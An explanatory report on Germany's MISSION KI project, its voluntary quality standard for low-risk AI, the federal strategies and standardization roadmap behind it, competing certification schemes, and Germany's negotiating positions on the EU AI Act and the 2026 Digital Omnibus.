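# MISSION KI in German AI policy: federal strategies, standardization and the EU AI Act

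## The federal strategies that produced MISSION KI

MISSION KI was a German federal project that ran from May 2023 to December 2025 and aimed to help German companies turn AI research into products that customers would trust. "KI" stands for *künstliche Intelligenz* (artificial intelligence), and the project's full name was the National Initiative for Artificial Intelligence and Data Economy. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport (BMDV) started the project, and acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, ran it. The project's best-known product, published in November 2025, is a voluntary quality standard for AI systems that are subject to few requirements under European law.

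MISSION KI is part of a wider debate in German policy about whether voluntary standards or binding law make an AI system trustworthy. State testing of the most capable models became a third option in June 2026, when the government decided to set up an AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI).

The ministry launched the project on 15 May 2023 as the National Initiative for the AI-based Transformation into the Data Economy (NITD). The launch announcement, idw's *Wissing startet Initiative für KI-Innovationen „Made in Germany“*, put federal funding at 32 million euros. The same figure appears in acatech's *MISSION KI* (2023), a press release issued that November, after the project had been renamed. On acatech's project page, also titled *MISSION KI*, the figure is 32.5 million, and the difference is probably due to rounding. Either figure comes to about a million euros a month for work under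 three pillars.

Under its first pillar, MISSION KI was to connect data spaces across sectors and borders. A data space is a decentralised arrangement in which companies and public bodies exchange data under common rules while each keeps control of its own. acatech had already led the creation of one for transport, the Mobility Data Space, and treated it as a blueprint. The project produced open-source tools for finding and sharing data across data spaces, and tested them in the Mobility Data Space, among others.

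The second pillar was trustworthy AI. To develop the tests behind a quality label, acatech assembled a consortium of six: the AI Quality & Testing Hub, CertifAI, the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, the consultancy PwC Germany, the TÜV AI Lab and the electrical engineering association VDE. At the launch, the ministry planned a single "quality and innovation centre", but by November 2023 it planned two. The public would be able to try out AI and debate its limits at the centre in Berlin, while companies would use the one in Kaiserslautern to get access to testing environments through the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), which is based there. According to acatech's later account, the centres gave founders, start-ups and small firms tailored support in developing trustworthy AI and had interactive exhibition rooms for everyone else.

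The third pillar, support for start-ups and technology transfer, produced the AI Founder Fellowship. The entry *MISSION KI* (2025) in the OECD's database of AI policies describes it as a programme for doctoral students and postdocs who wanted to build a company on their AI research. Project staff also matched small and medium-sized firms with AI developers. acatech's project page doesn't give the number of companies that came out of the fellowship or of firms that used the data tools, so it is evidence that the project built these things but not of how much difference they made.

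The second pillar has to be understood in light of the EU AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets companies' duties according to how risky their use of AI is. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. Providers of high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a medical device, may sell it only after a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a system meets the set requirements. Below the high-risk threshold, some uses carry disclosure duties (people must be told that they are talking to a chatbot), and most others, such as spam filters, face almost no specific duties. MISSION KI called everything below this threshold "low-risk AI". General-purpose AI models, which include large language models, have their own rules. The Act binds everyone in its scope, and authorities can fine those who break it. Formal standards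 come from recognised standards bodies and are voluntary, but some have legal effect. If the European Commission requested a standard and has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, it is a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A voluntary label has no such legal effect, and its value depends on what customers think of it.

### The AI Strategy and the Digital Strategy

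The policies that led to MISSION KI began in November 2018, when Angela Merkel's cabinet adopted the federal AI Strategy. The ministries for research, economic affairs and labour led it jointly. According to the OECD's summary, the government wanted to secure Germany's competitiveness and make Germany and Europe leading places for developing and using AI. It also wanted AI to serve the common good, and to embed it in society ethically, legally and institutionally through a broad public dialogue. The cabinet promised about 3 billion euros up to 2025 and at least 100 new professorships. It hoped that "AI made in Germany" would become a seal of quality known around the world. Five years later, MISSION KI set out to design such a seal.

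The government published an interim report in November 2019 and updated the strategy in December 2020, placing new emphasis on the pandemic, sustainability and climate protection. The pledge rose to 5 billion euros that year as part of the economic stimulus package. It covered several ministries' budgets and is a poor measure of how much they paid out. MISSION KI's budget equals well under one per cent of it. The transport ministry, BMDV's predecessor, was not among the three lead ministries. The AI Strategy supplied the idea of a German quality brand for AI, but the project itself came out of a different document.

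Olaf Scholz's government adopted the Digital Strategy in August 2022, with targets for 2025. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport (BMDV) coordinated it. AI was one of many topics in the strategy, which also covered public services and fibre-optic lines. The lines were to reach half of all households and businesses by the end of 2025. The similarly named "Digital Strategy 2025", which the Economics Ministry published in 2016 under an earlier government, set out ten steps for digitalising the economy and has no direct connection with MISSION KI.

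The 2022 strategy gave priority to lever projects (*Hebelprojekte*), which would make many other digital projects possible. They concerned networks and the availability of data, common technical standards, and digital identities with modern public registers. MISSION KI dealt with data and standards. In the launch announcement carried by idw, Volker Wissing, then the digital minister, justified the project by saying that AI developers needed easy access to data, clarity about future standards and tailored funding. The project's three pillars correspond almost item by item to these needs. A single method for testing AI or linking data spaces could in principle serve hundreds of companies that would otherwise each have to develop their own. Manfred Rauhmeier, acatech's managing director, described the project as a roof over existing initiatives.

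Wissing's second motive was to make the case for lighter AI law in Brussels. The EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act in the spring of 2023, and he said in the same announcement that he was fighting technology bans at EU level. A voluntary German standard fit that position.

### A new ministry and a roadmap without MISSION KI

The coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD that took office in May 2025 gave digital policy its own ministry for the first time, the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS). KI Bundesverband, Germany's AI industry association, welcomed the plan in *Bekenntnis zu einem starken KI-Deutschland ist erfolgt* (2025), but warned that everything would depend on how the coalition set the ministry up. MISSION KI moved to BMDS with the rest of the portfolio and spent its last months there. acatech's project page names BMDS as the funder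 but still carries a greeting from Wissing as minister, and the OECD entry, last updated on 25 December 2025, still lists BMDV as the responsible organisation.

The new ministry talked less about seals of quality and more about capacity. In its speech on its first year in office, printed in the Bundesregierung's *Bulletin Nr. 44-2* (2026), it said, "We don't just use AI, we build it." It said Germany needed its own rules, infrastructure and ecosystem for that, and promised to double data centre capacity by 2030 and quadruple the part for AI. Industry was pushing in a similar direction. *Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot machen* (2025), from the digital industry association Bitkom, asked for a quick national law to implement the AI Act and for data protection rules that would allow companies to train and use AI broadly.

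Two plans followed. The first belongs to the Hightech Agenda Deutschland, the government's innovation programme, for which the research ministry published an AI roadmap in May 2026, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). It has four goals: economic value from AI, computing and data capacity, a place in the next generation of AI, and AI in health care. Under each stand dated milestones, many with a number attached:

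| Milestone in the roadmap | Year |
|---|---|
| Access to a powerful AI foundation model in Germany | 2027 |
| Test centres and regulatory sandboxes for AI applications | 2028 |
| At least three European frontier AI labs | 2028 |
| More than 50% of small and medium-sized manufacturers using AI in core processes | 2029 |
| 4,000 German AI start-ups, four times the 2025 number | 2030 |
| 10% of economic output based on AI | 2030 |

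The roadmap does not mention MISSION KI or its quality standard. It covers the subjects of all three pillars but puts other organisations in charge of them. Shared data "ecosystems" are a milestone for 2030. Start-up support runs through AI NATION, a programme with hubs in Berlin, Munich and Darmstadt that offers founders six months of funding and mentoring. On trustworthy AI, the research ministry again uses the slogan AI "Made in Germany", describing such AI as trustworthy, safe, transparent, human-centred and sustainable in line with the AI Act, and promises to support the writing of the Act's standards. Its examples of existing test centres include the AI Quality & Testing Hub in Hesse, one of MISSION KI's six consortium partners, but neither of MISSION KI's own two centres.

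The gap may exist because MISSION KI had ended five months earlier and the roadmap lists measures that someone is still running. If so, no federal body had taken on the quality standard as a measure that the research ministry thought worth listing. Rivalry between the research ministry, which wrote the roadmap, and the digital ministry, which was responsible for MISSION KI, is a less likely explanation, because the roadmap credits programmes of the economics and labour ministries by name. A footnote makes every federal measure in the roadmap subject to available budget funds.

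### "KI-Nation Deutschland 2030" and its critics

The second plan, "KI-Nation Deutschland 2030", came out at the government's Digital Summit in Berlin in early November 2026. It is the final report of a task force that the National Security Council appointed that summer. Hesse (2026) reports in *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden* that the task force started work on 2 July under Markus Richter, a state secretary. The plan has 18 key measures, and state secretaries from the ministries are to meet at least once a quarter to check progress against the targets.

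The government argues that the plan is urgent. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *«Zeitfenster schließt sich bald»* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa, quotes the task force's view that Germany has a strong research base but risks falling further and further behind the United States and China. According to the task force, the next 12 to 18 months will decide whether Germany keeps up, and a country that fails to build its own foundations, talent and infrastructure in time will depend on other people's decisions. The plan therefore sets these targets for 2030: at least 80 per cent of large companies and 55 per cent of small and medium-sized ones should use AI, the number of AI start-ups should triple, and 90 per cent of federal authorities should have at least one AI application in their core work.

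Two days after the summit opened, the digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie published a sceptical assessment, *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026). The group notes that only ministries sat on the task force, and that many of the measures, such as EU funding programmes, data spaces, the data centre strategy and easier immigration for skilled workers, are familiar from the coalition agreements and digital strategies of recent years. It argues that the ministries have relabelled much old policy as AI policy, and that the new items so far lack money or regulatory substance. It also notes that the target year falls one year after the current parliament ends.

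The May roadmap supports them on several points. It already included the aim of earning a tenth of economic output with AI. It also had a start-up target, and the newer plan looks less ambitious here, since it aims to triple the number where the research ministry had wanted a fourfold increase (dpa does not give the new baseline, so the two may not be strictly comparable). Some repetition was inevitable because the task force's first job was a full stocktake of the AI measures already under way, according to *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Taskforce* (2026). Ministries had scattered their AI programmes over many documents, and a single list with targets and quarterly reviews may get more done than another round of new ideas. But the government itself speaks of a closing window, and if the next 18 months are decisive, a list of existing measures without new money is a weak response.

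The Zentrum does see something new in the plan's approach to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The approach has four tracks: secure access to the world's best models, European models as a fallback, specialised models for industries where German firms hold exclusive data, and research into alternative AI and chip designs. The Zentrum reads the first track as a decision to keep relying on American suppliers while describing this more favourably, and says funding will show whether the government is serious about the other three. The plan also commits all ministries to expanding DE-AISI, which the government had announced earlier.

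Other critics objected to the tone. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger told the summit that the country was divided into a "Team Yes" and a "Team No" on AI, and invited everyone to join "Team Yes". Menhard (2026) reports in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* that the organisers left civil society groups off the guest list or moved them to side events. Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, a trade association, told Menhard that politicians were right to take up the subject, but that the summit had offered hardly any substance on it.

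The Zentrum finds it most puzzling that the plan contains so little on EU law, including the AI Act. The research ministry had devoted several paragraphs to the Act in May, so the government clearly had things to say about it. The omission matters for MISSION KI's standard, which takes its scope from the Act's high-risk threshold and would need a place in any national account of how companies are to deal with the law. Neither dpa nor Hesse mentions the project in reporting on the plan, and the Zentrum's list of recycled measures includes data spaces but not MISSION KI. These sources cover only parts of a longer document, so the task force may have mentioned the project elsewhere in its report.

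## The case for voluntary standards: the DIN/DKE roadmap and the MISSION KI quality standard

Supporters of voluntary AI standards point out that a company buying an AI system below the AI Act's high-risk threshold can't easily tell whether the developer tested it well. The law doesn't require most providers of such systems to prove anything. A start-up that lacks a large vendor's reputation may therefore lose a sale to a worse product. If developers and buyers shared a set of criteria that someone could check, the start-up could show customers evidence of its system's quality without waiting for parliament to pass a law.

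MISSION KI's partners argued this way from the beginning. In Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), Hendrik Reese of PwC Germany expected demanding test standards to create fair and comparable market conditions and, in the best case, bring digital products to market sooner. Manfred Rauhmeier of acatech wanted a result that was usable, proportionate and adaptable. In VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), Nora Dörr, who managed the project at VDE, argued that clear guidance on where to improve a system helps start-ups and small companies most, because they have few staff and little money. VDE also expected public authorities to use the criteria to compare bids in tenders.

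All of this depends on the buyers, who have to know the standard and believe the results.

### DIN, DKE and the standardization roadmap

Two bodies organise formal standardization in Germany. DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, covers most fields. DKE covers electrical engineering, electronics and information technology, and belongs to both DIN and VDE. Committees of experts from companies, research, public authorities and civil society write the standards and must reach consensus on them.

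The *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of DIN's IT standards committee, distinguishes between a formal standard (*Norm*) and a specification. Before DIN adopts a formal standard, the public usually has four months to object to the draft. A specification needs less agreement, sometimes much less, and is quicker to produce. For AI, DIN and DKE run a joint committee that follows the work of the international and European AI committees and prepares German positions for their meetings. It met eight times in 2025, and its four working groups met another 35 times.

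DIN and DKE also produce the German Standardization Roadmap on AI, which the Economics Ministry commissioned as part of the federal AI Strategy. Editions appeared in 2020 and 2022. The roadmap is a work plan and places no requirements on products. Its contributors describe existing standards, look for gaps, and recommend how committees, researchers or legislators should address them. The foreword to the English edition, *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), justifies the large number of contributors on the grounds that only the early involvement of experienced people can produce standards that suit the market and people accept.

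More than 570 experts worked on the second edition. Four of its nine topics cut across industries: basic concepts, socio-technical systems, testing and certification, and safety and security. The other five are mobility, industrial automation, medicine, financial services, and energy and the environment. The experts identified 122 needs for action. DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024) assigns 88 of them to standardization, 14 to research and nine to legislators, and the rest are general recommendations and notes.

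By 4 December 2024, two years after the second edition, much of this work was still unfinished. DIN sorted the 88 standardization needs into six groups, from those nobody had addressed to those committees had fully met. The largest group held 35 per cent of the needs, so the committees had fully met at most that share. They had started specifications on the fairness of AI in finance, requirements for AI testing tools and measuring uncertainty in machine learning, among other subjects. DIN had also recruited 346 AI experts, 85 for standards committees and the rest for less formal working groups.

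The roadmap's general recommendations included a certification programme for AI across all industries. DIN's status report lists a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, as part of the response. The draft standard sets requirements for the bodies that certify how organisations manage AI. MISSION KI was developing its own test procedure at the time, but the report doesn't mention it.

### How an assessment works

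The MISSION KI quality standard is a procedure that a company can carry out on its own AI system. The partners presented it in Berlin on 26 November 2025 together with a digital test portal. They took its principles from the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019 and which also influenced the AI Act. acatech lists six quality dimensions, which it also calls values, and the criteria under each:

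| Quality dimension | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Performance and robustness; fallback plans and general safety |
| AI-specific cybersecurity | Resistance to attacks aimed at AI |
| Data quality, protection and governance | Data quality and integrity; protection of personal data; protection of proprietary data; data access |
| Non-discrimination | Avoidance of unjustified bias; accessibility and universal design; stakeholder participation |
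| Transparency | Traceability and documentation; explainability; external communication |
| Human oversight and control | Human capacity to act; human supervision |

The MISSION KI standard has no separate dimension for accountability or for the well-being of society and the environment, two of the seven requirements in the expert group's guidelines.

An assessment begins with a description of the use case, in which the company sets out the system's purpose, main components and interfaces, and where people will use it. In the protection needs analysis, the company then considers what damage the system could do if it didn't work as intended, and typically rates each need as high, moderate or low. At this stage it drops criteria that don't matter for the use case, which saves small firms work, but it can never drop reliability. In acatech's example of software that optimises power distribution,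 non-discrimination matters little because the software decides on technical grounds, while transparency matters a lot because operators and regulators must be able to see why it sent power where it did.

The company then grades the system with a catalogue that breaks each value down into criteria, each criterion into indicators and each indicator into observables (the "VCIO" model). An observable is something an assessor can check. Under transparency, for instance, a company might have to show that it kept records of its training data. The assessor grades each observable from A, the best, to D, which means the system doesn't meet the requirement. The grades depend on the company's analyses and the measures it has taken, and in some cases on whether it has expressly accepted the remaining risk.

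Much of the catalogue comes from three older documents: VDE SPEC 90012, a specification for describing the trustworthiness of AI systems; the AI assessment catalogue of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS; and AIC4, a set of criteria for AI cloud services from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The open-source test portal guides companies through the steps, stores their evidence and gives access to technical testing tools.

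Finally, the assessor compares the grades with the protection needs. Suppose a start-up has built a chatbot that answers residents' questions about parking permits for a city. A wrong answer could lead to a fine, so the start-up rates the protection need for performance and robustness as high. A high need requires an A. The start-up has tested the chatbot on several hundred typical questions and fixed the errors it found, but it hasn't tried misspelled questions or questions in simple German. The chatbot gets a B for this criterion and fails, even if it gets an A for documentation. The start-up can run the missing tests, improve the chatbot and assess it again.

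acatech describes the pass rule in two slightly different ways. In one passage every criterion has to reach the grade that its protection need requires. In another, the assessor gives an overall grade for each of the six values and compares that with the target. Under the second rule a good grade for fallback plans, which also belong to reliability, might save the chatbot, depending on how the grades combine. A buyer who compares two reports would want to know which rule the assessors used.

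The assessment report covers only the version of the system that the company assessed. It becomes invalid if the company changes the system's purpose or significantly modifies the software, or if conditions change so much that the old tests no longer fit. Developers who update their software every few weeks may therefore have to repeat parts of the assessment often. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on independent bodies that check AI, recommends continued verification after deployment for the same reason, using reports of incidents and real-world use. The MISSION KI standard comes with guidance on monitoring whether a result is still valid, but a company that assesses itself also has to notice when its report becomes invalid.

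acatech calls a pass a plausibility check: the measures that the company has documented appear appropriate for the needs it identified. The standard doesn't quantify the remaining risk. Two chatbots could both pass although one gives wrong answers twice as often as the other, and the grades alone might not reveal the difference.

The company also has to judge correctly that its system falls below the high-risk threshold. This can be hard, and some of acatech's own examples are close to that threshold. Under the AI Act, AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply is high-risk, and so is diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device. A company that misclassifies its system still has to meet its legal duties, even if it has a good MISSION KI report.

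### The standard's place beside the AI Act

The roadmap and the MISSION KI standard belong to different stages of standardization. DIN and DKE use the roadmap to identify missing formal standards, which committees then have to write. MISSION KI's partners wrote a finished standard in a project, outside that process and without DIN's public objection procedure. DIN offers to turn important specifications from industry consortia into formal standards, which would be one way to give the project's work more weight.

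A company that follows the MISSION KI standard gains no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Only harmonised standards provide one, and the committees drafting them are behind schedule. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on AI in May 2023. *Anhänge des Durchführungsbeschlusses der Kommission über einen Normungsauftrag* (Europäische Kommission, 2023) lists the requested standards, starting with risk management and the governance and quality of datasets. According to DIN, the committees had considerable trouble reaching consensus in 2025 and would miss the Commission's deadline, while standards for cybersecurity and digital product passports made better progress. One of the AI drafts, prEN 18286, covers the quality management systems that providers of high-risk AI need. DIN (2026) published the German version for comment on 20 February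 2026. The standard will have no legal effect until it is finished and the Commission has cited it. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties, which gives the committees more time.

The delay helps the case for informal standards somewhat. MISSION KI's partners announced their plan six months after the Commission's request and had a complete procedure two years later. But their job was easier, because only six organisations had to agree and nobody's access to the European market depended on what they wrote. The missing presumption of conformity also matters little to the standard's users. Providers of low-risk AI don't need it, because the high-risk requirements that these harmonised standards cover don't apply to their systems.

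For AI below the high-risk threshold, Article 95 of the AI Act requires member states and the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to encourage codes of conduct through which providers voluntarily apply some or all of the high-risk requirements. A code can also cover wider aims, such as the EU's ethics guidelines, environmental sustainability and AI literacy. Companies may write codes themselves or through associations, and the authorities must take the needs of small firms into account. Signing up to a code does not give a company a presumption of conformity.

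The MISSION KI standard would suit such a code well. It draws on the same ethics guidelines and is meant for the same small firms, and its grades could serve as the measurable indicators that Article 95 requires for codes with wider aims. But acatech describes it as a voluntary framework and doesn't mention Article 95. If the federal government or an industry association adopted it as a code, it would have a recognised place under the Act and an organisation with a reason to keep it up to date.

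### From a seal to a self-assessment

In 2023 the partners planned a more ambitious scheme, a voluntary seal of quality. Fraunhofer IAIS argued that a seal would give private and industrial users more certainty and could set minimum requirements for the market. In 2025 the partners instead published a self-assessment procedure, with optional validation by an outside auditor. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* still uses the heading "Voluntary AI quality label", although the text below it refers to a minimum standard.

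VDE did not explain the change in its launch announcement. One likely reason is that a seal needs a permanent owner to decide which auditors may award it and to withdraw it from companies that misuse it, and MISSION KI's funding ended a month after the launch. A document and an open-source portal can remain available after a project ends, even without such an owner.

A developer's self-assessment can be enough for low-risk AI, such as a tool that sorts holiday photos. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that lawmakers reserve independent checks for systems that need them, based on criteria such as how severe and reversible the possible harm is and how much autonomy the system has. The paper cites a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026) whose respondents found independent verification bodies useful mainly for high-risk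 uses.

But this argument concerns safety, and the partners also promised commercial benefits. A customer may distrust a harmless product because it might not work. If the supplier has graded its own product, the customer has to trust the supplier or check the evidence. A large company or a public authority might have staff who can do that, but a small business probably wouldn't.

### Uptake and rival marks

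There is little evidence that companies use the standard. In January 2026 its entry in the OECD's catalogue listed no use cases. This means little on its own, because the standard was two months old and companies have to submit use cases themselves. In February VDE began to offer help with assessments. The service, described in VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), starts with a workshop, continues with advice on each step and ends with a report. VDE and the customer write the report together, so it isn't an independent validation. VDE names no customers. It also advertises the standard as a way to demonstrate clearly that a system is safe and reliable, which is more than a plausibility check can show.

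Other organisations have also seen a lack of practical help for low-risk AI. In July 2026, eight months after MISSION KI published its quality standard, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's data protection commissioner published a guide for small authorities and companies, LfDI MV's *Datenschutzkonformer und digital-souveräner Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz mit beschränktem oder minimalem Risiko* (2026). The commissioner's office wrote it because most existing guides deal with high-risk AI. The guide is for organisations that use AI and concentrates on data protection, so it doesn't replace a quality standard for developers.

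The strongest competition comes from the TÜV organisations, known in Germany for car inspections, which plan to start a joint AI certification programme in 2027. *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, a report in a German IT magazine, describes three modules that customers can choose separately: AI Core Check, AI Risk Coverage and AI Assurance. How much evidence a company has to provide depends on the use and its risk. The pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and the care-advice project CoPilot Pflege. Hesse (2026) reports in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* that the TÜV organisations intend to use the pilot results in the final criteria. The TÜV AI Lab, which the TÜV companies set up together, had been one of MISSION KI's partners.

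The TÜV organisations cite their own survey of the German public as evidence of demand. In it, 73 per cent considered voluntary certificates and seals from independent bodies important. Asked whom they trusted to test AI reliably, 55 per cent chose independent testing organisations and 6 per cent chose manufacturers. The TÜV organisations sell such tests, so they have an interest in these answers, and the survey covered the public rather than corporate buyers. But the gap is large, and a self-assessment without outside validation leaves testing to the manufacturer, the option only 6 per cent chose.

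Smaller schemes already exist. TÜV Saarland Solutions' *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) sets out public requirements for a tested AI application. Companies must monitor the system in operation, log relevant events and describe how they develop and test it. In Austria, TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture between TÜV AUSTRIA and two research partners in Upper Austria, has developed a test scheme for independent certification, according to APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026). A start-up has to guess which of several marks its customers will recognise, an uncertainty that a national seal might have removed.

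North Rhine-Westphalia has been working on methods for such tests through its project ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("certified AI"), which presented its final results on 7 December 2026. Fraunhofer IAIS led the project, with DIN, BSI and three universities as partners. They developed criteria under six headings that largely match MISSION KI's, built a test platform and prototype tools, and tried them out with companies from several industries. Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Qualität made in NRW* (2026) presents the project as groundwork for future test laboratories.

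The project also produced a new edition of the Fraunhofer catalogue that refers extensively to the AI Act. Users have downloaded the catalogue more than 7,000 times since 2021, though downloads show interest rather than use. MISSION KI based its criteria partly on an earlier edition. Those criteria may soon need revision, but the project no longer exists to revise them. Maximilian Poretschkin of Fraunhofer IAIS, who also worked on MISSION KI, points out that AI systems now plan and act on their own, which creates new problems for testers.

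The developers' best reply to the critics is that small firms need something cheap. Dörr's argument about limited staff and money applies even more strongly to an outside audit, which a start-up would have to pay for before it has many customers. A free procedure that takes some staff time is better than a certificate the firm never buys, and it can find weaknesses in a product even if no one else reads the report. The standard is therefore worth using to improve software, but it is weaker as a sales argument because a careless competitor can also afford a self-assessment. Outside validation would help distinguish careful firms from careless ones, but at a cost that the developers wanted to spare small firms.

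## How much the law should require: Germany's positions on the EU AI Act

The MISSION KI standard covers AI systems on which the AI Act places few duties or none, so its role depends on how much the Act requires. Successive German governments wanted the Act to require less than the European Parliament did. They argued that Europe should regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying models largely unregulated, and later they asked for simpler rules and more time. Germany still voted for the Act in February 2024, and since July 2026 it has had a central authority to enforce the law.

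### Self-regulation for foundation models

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 set duties according to a system's intended use. This worked poorly for foundation models (the term then used for general-purpose AI models), because a model that can write poems, mark essays and rank job applicants has no single use. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* describes the attempts to fix this. In May 2022 France, as chair of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, proposed rules for foundation models regardless of use. ChatGPT came out that November, and in June 2023 the Parliament voted for duties on all foundation models. The Commission then proposed two tiers, with light duties for most models and stricter ones for the most capable.

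Companies lobbied against these plans. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, including the heads of Siemens and E.ON, warned in *Open Letter EU AI Act* (2023) that the Parliament's version would make Europe fall behind the United States. In November the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two tiers, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported.

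On the weekend of 18 November, the German, French and Italian governments took a common position on the AI Act. Their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), argues that the risks of AI lie in its applications. It rejects the two tiers and "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposes "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

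The mandatory part was a model card, a document in which the developer describes what a model can do and where its limits are. The governments gave examples of what it would contain, including the number of parameters (a measure of model size), the intended use, the results of bias studies, and security tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report a developer's breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first. The governments would consider them only after an observation period and an impact assessment, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules without correcting the problem.

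The codes were to follow principles agreed by the G7 and the approach of Article 69 of the draft Act. That article became today's Article 95, on voluntary codes for low-risk AI. The three governments in effect proposed to treat the most powerful models much like low-risk software, but with a compulsory model card.

Germany's Economics Ministry and Digital Ministry both defended the paper. Wissing said in Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) that "we need to regulate the applications and not the technology" if Europe wanted to play in the top AI league. The German developer Aleph Alpha and its French counterpart Mistral AI had campaigned for the same principle. Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's founder, argued at an event in October that uses needed regulation but the underlying technology did not. Economics minister Robert Habeck, on the same panel,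 said smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha might struggle with rules that a very large one could manage. The government was also defending one of its own suppliers, since public authorities were starting to buy Aleph Alpha's products, according to TIME, and Wissing wanted to bring one of them into the federal administration.

KI Bundesverband (German AI Association, 2023) supported the paper only in part. It agreed that the Act should focus on uses, and it opposed classifying models by the computing power used to train them. But many of its members build products on other companies' models. It wanted developers to be required to give these firms a defined minimum of documentation, because a small company that puts a poorly documented model into a high-risk product takes on a liability it can't manage.

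In the Parliament, an official told Euractiv (2023) that the paper was "a declaration of war".

On 24 November, within a week of the paper, MISSION KI announced its testing consortium. According to acatech, Wissing used the occasion to call for European regulation "that is open to innovation instead of technology bans". acatech's announcement doesn't mention the joint paper. The consortium was to test applications rather than the underlying models that the paper concerned.

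### The Act as adopted

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. It kept the codes and documentation from the joint paper but made the underlying duties binding. It also included the second tier that the three governments had opposed.

| | Joint paper, November 2023 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A model card for each model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
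| Most capable models | No separate tier | Extra duties to test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect against attacks |
| Role of codes | The main instrument | One way to show compliance with the legal duties |
| Sanctions | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. KI Bundesverband had called this kind of threshold impractical. The final rules were stricter than a compromise the Commission had suggested on 19 November, under which the most powerful models would have faced only a non-binding code in addition to the basic rules.

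The government still praised parts of the Act. In its statement on the vote, BMWK (2024), the Economics Ministry at the time, credited German advocacy with keeping the duties for general-purpose models limited and simple. Codes of practice drawn up with the industry would fill in the details until harmonised standards were ready. The ministry also praised the exclusion of research from the Act, the limits on biometric surveillance, and Germany's proposal for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new systems under an authority's supervision.

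These gains didn't satisfy Wissing, who opposed the Act until three days before the vote. "I campaigned until the very end for more innovation-friendly rules," he said in Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024), while calling the result a workable compromise. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU: Member states unanimously approve AI Act*, reported that his coalition partners had left him isolated. The industry association KI Bundesverband (2024) criticised the Act's definition of AI but warned on 26 January that rejection might do more damage, since European elections were approaching and companies could face months of uncertainty. All member states approved the text on 2 February. Coalition politics and timing thus mattered at least as much to Germany's approval as the contents of the Act.

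Wissing then turned to how Germany would apply the law. In *AI is the Key to European Competitiveness*, he presented MISSION KI's voluntary standard as a way to guarantee quality "without inhibiting innovation". He added that the standard guaranteed compliance with European AI rules because it drew on the EU's ethics guidelines. But the guidelines are not the law, so drawing on them does not guarantee compliance.

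### What Germany got from the Digital Omnibus

Friedrich Merz's government made similar complaints about the finished Act. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, digital minister Karsten Wildberger called regulation too complicated. Germany and France had already sent the Commission largely coordinated requests, according to heise online's *European Digital Summit*. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said at the summit that the Commission would postpone and adapt parts of the AI Act, as both governments had asked.

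In *Zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*, a speech to the Bundestag in March, Wildberger (2026) made the case with the example of a founder from Munich whose AI made production up to 20 per cent more efficient. He said her first customer was American because the legal framework there was quicker and simpler to deal with. He didn't say which European rule had held her up. The Act's high-risk duties had not begun to apply, so at most she or her customers were worried about duties still to come.

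The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. High-risk uses that the Act lists individually, such as hiring, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year longer (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The Omnibus also added a ban on apps that generate fake nude images of people.

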